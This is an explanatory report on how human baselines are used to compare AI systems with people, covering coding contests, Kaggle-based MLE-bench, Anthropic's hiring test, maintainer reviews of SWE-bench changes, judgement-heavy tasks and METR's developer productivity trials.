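Contests and hiring tests produce human results that evaluators do not have to pay for. Hundreds or thousands of people attempt the same problems under fixed rules, and those who want the prize or the job have good reason to try hard. The 75 past competitions in one machine learning benchmark offered almost $2 million in prizes, compared with about $150,000 that METR spent on baselining. Many contests also publish their results. But organisers choose the time limit, equipment and scoring to rank people, and an AI system rarely competes under exactly the same conditions.

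### The ICPC World Finals

University students compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in teams of three. At the 2025 world finals in Baku, each team had five hours and one computer (UBC, 2025) to solve 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University came first with 11 problems solved, the last of them two minutes before the end, and no other team solved more than ten (ICPC, 2025).

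The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. It had the same five hours as the human teams, and an official ICPC judge marked its submissions. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. For comparison, the winning human team made 21 submissions to solve 11 problems.

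The larger differences were in computing and teamwork. Three students had to share a keyboard, while OpenAI used several models that could run in parallel. Willison (2025) reports that the system could run its code but had no internet access. OpenAI had not trained a model specially for the contest, though its general models had presumably learned from older contest problems, as had the students.

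An AI system solved more of these problems in five hours than the best student team did, but the result does not show what the students could have done with more time. A team that was still solving problems in the last two minutes might have finished the twelfth in another hour. The comparison has not been repeated. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave November 2026 as the date of the next finals, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

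### AtCoder's finals in 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, holds annual finals for the strongest individual programmers. In the algorithm division, contestants find exact solutions to mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, they look for the best answer they can find to one open-ended problem, much as in RE-Bench. In 2025, the heuristic contestants had ten hours to plan a robot's path across a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025).

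The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won with about 1.81 trillion points, and an OpenAI model came second with 1.65 trillion. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) adds that everyone used identical hardware and had to wait five minutes between submissions. Dębiak wrote afterwards that he had slept ten hours in three days.

In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, but Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed this was hard to predict.

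According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), contestants in the algorithm division had seven hours for five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, which corresponds to the two easiest problems and one of the hardest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours the system was still failing on the two hardest problems. But it had already solved the other three, and no person had solved more than one, so it would also have led a two-hour contest.

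These are unusually demanding human baselines. AtCoder invites 12 people to each division based on a year's results, so one lucky day is not enough to qualify. An ordinary AtCoder contest is a less certain standard because a single contest leaves more room for luck. Sakana AI relied on one such contest when it concluded that agents can match or exceed top human experts. Its agent finished ahead of 804 people, many of whom were presumably not experts.

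People and AI systems had the same number of hours in the finals, but different amounts of computing. OpenAI's 2026 entry used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small control program that let it use more computing during the contest. A person has no similar way to fit ten hours of thinking into one. Still, Sakana won after spending only about $1,300 on computing, which would pay for less than nine hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed.

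The 2026 results justify the claim that AI beats the best contest programmers at contest problems within contest time limits. They are weaker evidence about programming jobs, because each problem came with complete instructions and nobody had to learn an existing codebase first.

### Released models and the informatics olympiad

OpenAI entered special systems in these finals, but models that anyone can use now do as well on another well-known contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants in 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100% on three years of IOI problems in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, at an average cost of $5 to $7 per test.

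In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), the models could write and test code without internet access, but unlike contestants, they could not submit a draft to find out its score. Prior exposure is also unlikely to explain their results, at least on the newest problems. Zhong's *IOI 2026* (2026) dates that year's olympiad to August, and Vals AI says the models' training ended before the problems were released. The IOI is now saturated, and a contestant could at best tie with these two models on points.

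Contest rankings may also become harder to use as records of what people can do unaided. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) proposes banning generative AI from the platform's short heuristic contests and considers separate human-only and AI-assisted divisions for the long ones. An evaluator would need to know which rules applied before using a ranking as a baseline.

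### MLE-bench and Kaggle medals

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants build models that make predictions from a set of data, such as how quickly a vaccine molecule will break down, and the most accurate models win. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 past competitions into a benchmark for agents. An agent has 24 hours for each one. A program then scores its predictions, finds where that score would have placed on the original leaderboard and awards a medal if the place is high enough:

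| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |

The benchmark's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, so a bronze counts as much as a gold. In a competition with 90 teams, 36th place earns a bronze. Casual entrants can inflate an agent's rank, as in the security contests. If 30 of the 90 teams barely took part, an agent in 36th place would be in the bottom half of the 60 serious teams. A medal is much harder to win in a competition with thousands of serious teams.

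Several other differences make the comparison inexact, and they do not all favour the agent. Contestants often had weeks or months and could submit up to five times a day to see how they were doing, while agents can only check that their file is valid. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually had to set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test. Agents then have slightly less training data than the contestants had and are scored on different examples, which could change the result near a medal threshold.

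On the other hand, agents can use methods that did not exist when people competed. Their training data may also include the winners' explanations of their solutions, which Kaggle users often post after a competition. To test whether this had helped GPT-4o, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. Its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This suggests that GPT-4o gained little from having seen the competitions before, but Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

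### How good are agents at MLE-bench now?

The best agent on *MLE-bench* in 2024, based on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts at each, it would have won at least one medal in 34.1%. Because results vary between attempts, OpenAI's guidance for the benchmark recommends running an agent at least three times and reporting the average.

The highest published result for the full benchmark appears to be 80%, from August 2026. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system won 60 medals, 49 of them gold, for $3,054 in model costs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, won 55 medals, 34 of them gold, with Claude Opus 4.8, but cost $38,370. Praxist runs several agents in parallel, compares their results and passes on what they learned to the next round, so its result is closer to that of an organised team than to that of one person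 making one attempt. Li and colleagues caution that their figures are not comparable with the benchmark's public leaderboard.

Winning medals in 80% of competitions does not mean outperforming 80% of machine learning engineers. *MLE-bench* reports that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, but these people chose which competitions to enter and won their medals over years. Nobody has measured how many medals they would win with 24 hours per competition, today's software and the benchmark's new test data.

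*The FM Agent* (2025), by contrast, overstates what medals show. It treats another agent's medals as a sign that the agent can exceed most human machine learning researchers on certain complex tasks. But Kaggle entrants are not a representative sample of researchers, and they worked under different conditions from the agent. The medals support the narrower claim that current agents, given clean data and a clear goal, can usually build a predictive model good enough to place high in an old competition.

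A proper human baseline would cost far more than reusing the leaderboards. Paying one person $150 an hour to spend eight hours on each competition would cost $90,000 and provide only one attempt at each.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Since early 2024, Anthropic has given applicants for its performance engineering team, which makes AI software run faster, a take-home test designed by Tristan Hume. Applicants had to make a program for a simulated AI chip run in as few clock cycles, the chip's basic steps, as possible. They had four hours at first and later two. About 1,000 people took the test over the first year and a half. Unlike most baseliners, they were competing for a job, and they could use AI tools.

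In Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, the models' progress is easy to follow. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume rewrote the test to start at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, but within months Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best applicant on the new version too:

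| Attempt | Working time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best applicant, with AI help | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after Anthropic improved its set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |

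The tie at 1,790 cycles is hard to interpret because both sides had help. Opus 4.5 stopped early after concluding that no further improvement was possible, and it found the crucial trick only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. The best applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4. The result of 1,579 cycles is better evidence that the model was ahead at two hours. Applicants typically spent half of that time reading and understanding the problem, and the researchers in *PaperBench* also began their attempts this way.

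With unlimited time, the fastest human solution was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced, even when Claude used a great deal of computing. But this comparison only covers models up to Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Anthropic could no longer use a two-hour score to tell its best applicants from its own model, but the score was only indirect evidence that the model could do the job. The test had predicted people's job performance well, and one early applicant with an outstanding score went on to solve a serious problem that was blocking a launch. A person who optimises code well for two hours probably has other skills the job needs, but a model with the same score may not. Hume writes that the engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems work correctly,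 which are hard to test objectively in a short time. Anthropic was still hiring people to do this work.

Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a similar experience at another company, where Opus 4.5 solved a new hiring test almost at once. Hume's first replacement problem, taken from real work at Anthropic, also failed. Engineers elsewhere had often faced similar problems, and Opus 4.5 had probably learned from their solutions. Hume then switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, unlike ordinary programming, and kept them because people could still outperform the model. Early scores agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work, so the puzzles may be good for choosing between applicants, but they would be a biased baseline for Opus 4.5 because Hume had selected puzzles on which the model was weak.

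## Does matching people on an automatically scored task mean matching them at work?

Computer programs graded most of the tests described so far. A program can run code and check the answers, but it cannot easily measure whether colleagues could work with that code. Maintainers usually read a proposed change before they merge it (add it to the project). They may send back working code if it is hard to follow, lacks documentation or tests, or duplicates something already in the project. These faults make more work later, when someone has to change code they don't understand or a new bug goes unnoticed because nobody wrote a test for it.

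Other work can't be checked quickly. A research manager who chooses between two projects may wait a year for the result of the one they pick and will never see the result of the other.

Evaluators can assess such qualities with review-based scoring, in which people judge whether the work is usable as it stands. Reviews are slow and expensive, and reviewers often disagree, so an agent's score means little until the evaluator knows how the same reviewers score human work.

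### Working code that needed repairs

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two ways of scoring on 18 real issues (requests for a fix or new feature) from two large open-source projects. The issues came from a trial of how AI affects developers' speed, so METR knew that the maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues. METR then ran the original developers' tests, which the agent had not seen.

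The agent's solutions passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR staff also read one randomly chosen solution for each of 15 issues, and found none that the projects could have merged without changes. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair a solution, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers typically took to do the whole job.

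One issue was a request for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting multi-character emoji. The agent's version worked as well as the human one and passed the tests. But it was longer than necessary, partly because it didn't use a counting function the project already had, and it lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR put the time to fix these problems at 15 minutes.

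The reviewers found the following problems in the 15 solutions:

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 | 2 |

The finding that none of the 15 solutions was usable is weaker evidence of a gap between tests and reviews than it seems. Eleven of them had already failed the tests, so the comparison depends on the other four. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were usable, four chosen at random would all be unusable about one time in 16. The reviewers were also METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, and they applied the high standards of two mature projects with hundreds of contributors, which require more documentation than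 code for a one-off analysis needs.

The study also had no human baseline for the reviews. METR knew how long the maintainers had taken, but it did not have its reviewers do a blind review of the maintainers' work.

### Judging people's accepted work a second time

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) filled this gap. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which changes came from people, although they may have recognised some.

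The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. This figure is a human baseline for the grading itself. If maintainers turn down almost a third of the work that their own projects once accepted, an evaluator can't reasonably expect an agent to reach 100%. METR therefore calculated

adjusted score = agent's acceptance rate ÷ acceptance rate of the human changes.

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning its changes are half as likely to be accepted as human changes that had already been merged. The automatic scores don't need this adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

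After the adjustment, the agents' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so about a third of that gap came from the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency. METR concluded that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

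The 68% is an estimate from 47 changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. The agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR treats the 68% as exact in its published intervals.

METR attributes much of the maintainers' rejection of human work to differences of opinion about final details. The maintainers' other ratings support this, since on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being ready to merge. METR then repeated its analysis with a more lenient standard, counting any change that was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so disagreement about final details can't explain most of the gap between the agents' two scores.

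#### Finished work against first attempts

The comparison is still unequal because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the 47 human changes were final versions. Human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore says that it is not comparing AI with people under equal conditions, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the agents' faults.

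People's first attempts can also fail review. When METR gave outside contractors problems from its own codebase, maintainers gave full marks to only two of the four solutions. A better baseline for SWE-bench Verified would use first drafts from engineers who had never worked on the project, mixed with the agents' changes so that reviewers would not know which were which. Alternatively, evaluators could let agents respond to reviewers' comments and compare how long people and agents take to produce a change that the maintainers accept.

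Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests can be too strict when they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. METR looked for this error by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected an acceptable solution on only one of the 27 issues these changes covered. The check was small, but correcting for this error barely changed the results.

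#### What the choice of grader does to a time horizon

METR also calculated time horizons from the two sets of scores, using the benchmark's time estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. For GPT-5, the horizon fell from 39 minutes to 2. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, and METR is confident only that automatic scoring makes horizons much longer.

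In their comments, the maintainers rated GPT-5's code quality well below that of Anthropic's models, which is consistent with its larger drop. Two models with similar test scores can therefore leave a reviewer with quite different amounts of work.

#### Have later models closed the gap?

The August 2025 study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now many generations old, and the newest model in the maintainers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Between those two releases, models' failures were already becoming less serious. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of the rejected changes worked and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

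A harder test from June 2026 suggests that review was still an obstacle. The software company Cognition had more than 20 open-source maintainers write the grading criteria for its FrontierCode benchmark. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Hyrax's headline that 86.6% of AI changes fail is misleading because the figure covers only those tasks. Hyrax also gives no score for people. If maintainers accept only 68% of finished human work on ordinary issues, they might accept far less on the hardest tasks, and the 13.4% can't be interpreted without that human acceptance rate.

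### Messier tasks

Work differs from benchmarks in other ways besides code review. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure these by checking the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 "messiness" factors. A task gained a point, for example, if the situation could change while the agent was working, a mistake could be impossible to undo, resources were limited, the agent had to search for information it needed, or it had not been told exactly how its work would be scored.

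The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each additional point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from how long the task takes people. If an agent succeeded on 60% of fairly tidy two-hour tasks, it would succeed on about 36% of two-hour tasks that scored three points higher for messiness.

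When Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, agents succeeded less often on the messier half, but their success rates rose about as quickly on both. If the same held for ordinary jobs, messiness would delay agents' progress without stopping it. Even the messier half was tidy compared with most jobs, though, so the result is weak evidence about work that would score 12 or 15 for messiness.

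The maintainers' reviews also leave it unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores was widening, narrowing or staying the same. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and the standard error grew to 12.1.

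Companies have begun to publish evidence from their employees' work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that METR-style 80% time horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 110 days.

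The size of those ratios is uncertain. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using METR's measurements of the same models. The companies may also have used times for employees who already know the project, while METR uses times for newcomers. That would shorten the internal horizons even if the agents did equally well. The direction of the gap is still believable, since it agrees with the maintainers' reviews and the messiness scores.

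### Work with no quick check

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with new time horizons and with tasks that depend on professional judgement. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* that METR often could not find experts who did better than the best models on programming and optimisation tasks. The results were much less favourable to AI when nobody could check an answer quickly.

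#### Designing evaluations

One task asked agents to invent tests that would help METR study AI progress, and METR's researchers scored the proposals. Antipov writes that the researchers found none informative enough to include in their report. The agents kept proposing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when METR had asked for something else.

Newsroom America reports that the best designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Presumably, METR could still learn too little from a competent design for it to be worth using.

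The standard is METR's idea of acceptable work, not a human baseline. Antipov and Newsroom America mention no group of people given the same assignment under the same conditions. Many experienced engineers might also fail to design a test that METR wanted to use. The result shows that the agents could not yet replace METR's own staff at this work, but not how they compare with other professionals.

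METR also tested whether models could do the grading. The models' scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' when a weaker model had done the work, but were too high when that model was as capable as the grader or more so. Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's work 0.2 points higher on average than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pass mark were 0.6, an error of that size would let work that deserved 0.5 pass.

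This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to make review-based scoring cheap. AI graders have done well when given a detailed list of points to check, as in the reverse-engineering study by Doria and colleagues. Without such a list, they seem least reliable on work from the newest models, which evaluators most want to grade.

#### Scoring philosophical arguments

METR did compare models' scores with experts' on its other judgement task, which was to score criticisms of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than the estimated level of agreement among experts who had five minutes per item. No public model reached the level of experts who had 15 minutes, so an evaluator who allowed only five minutes would have wrongly reported that AI was ahead of experts in general.

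*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) provides an example of such scoring. Experts read a text that defends a position, then a critique of it. They rate how central the criticised point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, how correct and clear the critique is, and how much of it is irrelevant, then give an overall mark. Letting models reason at length before answering usually did not improve their scores on this dataset.

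Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a similar test called LMCA. According to Epoch AI, it contains 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings in total, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. Every argument has at least one rating, so at most 679 can have a second, and more than half must depend on a single expert's rating.

A model can beat the agreement between two experts and still fall well short of perfect judgement. Suppose the experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and each rating is the argument's true quality plus an independent error. A perfect judge would then have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with either expert, and the average of three other experts would reach about 0.61. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would therefore beat a typical individual expert but do no better than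 a panel of three.

#### Choosing what to study

Baig and colleagues reduced disagreement in their test of AI safety proposals by letting researchers discuss their differences and revise their scores. They then kept only the pairs on which researchers felt strongly confident. Even on these relatively clear choices, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers less often than another researcher would have. The filtering also removed the closest decisions, so the test provides little evidence about the cases where good judgement may be most valuable.

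Models can also be good at one part of a research project and poor at another. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its June 2026 release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

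Antipov attributes the difference largely to how developers train models. A training program can run code and immediately reward the model if it works, but finding out whether a research idea was good may take months of experiments. The same delay makes progress hard to measure, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

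## What can be measured once the people themselves work with AI?

Most human baselines depend on finding people who will do the work without AI. Such people are becoming harder to find, because professional developers now use AI for much of their work and many refuse to give it up for an experiment. Evaluators can still make useful comparisons, but these measure different things.

Suppose a computer scores attempts at a programming task out of 100. A professional working unaided averages 50, an agent working alone averages 60, and a professional using that agent averages 75 (all three scores are invented).

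| Comparison | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against unaided people | 60 to 50 | Does AI do this task better than a person could? |
| People with AI against unaided people | 75 to 50 | How much does AI help a person? |
| AI alone against people with AI | 60 to 75 | Does a person still add anything? |

In this example, the agent outscores the professional, but a company that removed the professional would lose 15 points. If a better agent scored 80 alone and the professional using it also scored 80, uplift would rise from 25 points to 30 while the professional's contribution fell to zero. Similarly, a strong chess player working with a program could for some years beat the program alone, until programs became so good that the player added nothing. The online essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* calls the difference between people with AI and AI alone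 the "cyborg gap".

Time horizons compare AI working alone with people working without it. Anthropic's researchers already use AI, so judging whether AI has reached the company's threshold of replacing its entire research staff requires a comparison with people who use AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known measurement of uplift in software comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

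Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Because the developers had defined the work beforehand, splitting one job into several when using AI could not inflate the results. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. The issues took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

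When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other issues, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they worked, including any time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
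|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

An issue that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 80.

To calculate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

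log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Including the forecast matters because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. Simply dividing one group's average time by the other's would have given a slowdown of 34%.

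The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so it barely excluded zero. The developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time was far outside the interval, and that error is the trial's firmest result. It also means that an evaluator can't let baseliners use AI and then rely on their estimates of how long the task would have taken without it.

METR staff labelled 143 hours of the recordings to measure how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

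### Objections to the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, including several flaws that could have produced it artificially. One was cheating, but developers used AI in only three of the 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden. Another was error in self-reported times, which made little difference. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports.

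A more serious objection is that many developers were still learning to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more experience than that was faster with AI. One person is too few to show that practice was the reason. Becker and colleagues also point out that heavy users may lose some of their ability to work without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if it made nobody faster.

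Developers in the trial necessarily knew whether they were using AI, and several said that taking part had led them to overuse it. Those who reported using AI as they normally would were slowed by a similar amount, which is evidence against overuse as the cause of the slowdown, though the groups were small.

One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it was quite plausible that AI had slowed developers on this kind of task in early 2025. The participant thought the evidence was less clean than it looked and worried mainly that people would misread it as a general result. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing the result, and they found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown. An earlier study found that AI made developers 56% faster at building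 a basic web server from scratch.

These replies make it unlikely that a simple flaw produced the slowdown. But 16 maintainers are a narrow reference population, and their tools are now many generations old, so the 19% slowdown is of little use for estimating uplift today.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI.

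METR (2026) nevertheless reports the raw results. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw results alone don't establish the "material acceleration" that METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) the data suggest. METR bases that claim on what developers said about the work missing from the trial.

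In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also did not finish tasks once they learned they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

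Lower pay may have been part of the problem. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but the trial can't separate the two explanations because it changed both the tools and the pay.

### How withheld tasks hide the benefit

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight are small repairs, on which AI saves little time, and two are large features with a lot of routine code, on which it saves a great deal.

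| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 small repairs | 2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 2 large features | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| All ten together | 36 in total | 18.4 in total | 49% |

The developer does not want to risk spending ten hours on a feature, so they submit only the repairs. The coin flips are still fair and the times accurate, but the trial measures a saving of 10% instead of 49%. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it gives no information about tasks that nobody submitted.

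The size of the bias also depends on how the evaluator averages. METR's equation uses logarithms and weights every task equally, regardless of length. With all ten tasks included, it would give a saving of about 33%, because 0.9^0.8 × 0.2^0.2 is 0.67. Leaving out the two features would still cut the result by more than two thirds.

Abandoning a task after the coin flip has a similar effect. If the developer submits all ten tasks, and chance puts four repairs and one feature in each group, the average time with AI is 1.84 hours. If the developer then abandons the feature they have to do without AI, the average without AI is 2 hours, and AI appears to save only 8%. Correcting for the forecasts would raise this only to 10%, since no feature done without AI remains for comparison.

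The 30% to 50% in METR's surveys is a share of developers, so it can't be used to work out what share of the work was missing. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, and that the true saving was probably larger than the measured one. That is the most likely direction of the bias, but other problems make its size hard to judge. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, and others worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer gives it 15 minutes of attention, the task could count as 15 minutes or as more than an hour.

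Assigning each developer to use AI on all their tasks or on none would stop them from choosing tasks to suit task-by-task random assignment. But METR expects even more developers would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. More people might follow the rules if experiments were shorter and more intensive and paid more.

METR has also looked for evidence that does not need a group without AI. *Notas de investigación*, METR's list of research notes, describes a study in which Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the time saved. In another note, Thomas Kwa uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have at least doubled individual researchers' productivity.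 The gap between an eightfold increase in code and a twofold lower bound on productivity shows how much such estimates depend on the model used to interpret the data.

### Are people slower without AI than they used to be?

Even a developer who agrees to work unaided may no longer provide the same baseline as in 2023. They may have forgotten commands and libraries that AI now handles for them, or have arranged their tools and habits around an agent. They may also dislike working without AI and put in less effort. Any of these would make the same task take them longer.

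In a hypothetical example that has circulated online, a METR task that took people eight hours in 2024 now takes them 20. These figures are not based on measurements, but if they were right, an agent that solved half of such tasks would have a 20-hour horizon by the new timing and an eight-hour horizon by the old one. That difference is a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings, which is nearly five months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 110 days.

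Mixing old and new timings would be worse than using either alone. METR timed many of its short tasks before agents were in common use, but the new long tasks needed to extend the benchmark would be timed afterward. If the best agents' true horizon rose from one hour to eight, it would have doubled three times. But if people had become slower at working unaided and now took 20 hours on the eight-hour tasks, the horizon would appear to have doubled 4.3 times. The extra 1.3 doublings would come from the decline in people's unaided speed.

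The bias could also run the other way. The developers who still volunteer to work without AI may be those who never relied on it, and they may be as fast as ever. They would then be a sound baseline for the profession before AI, but unrepresentative of developers today. Competitive programmers still practise unaided, but contest problems are much shorter than the day-long tasks that benchmarks now need, and less like professional work.

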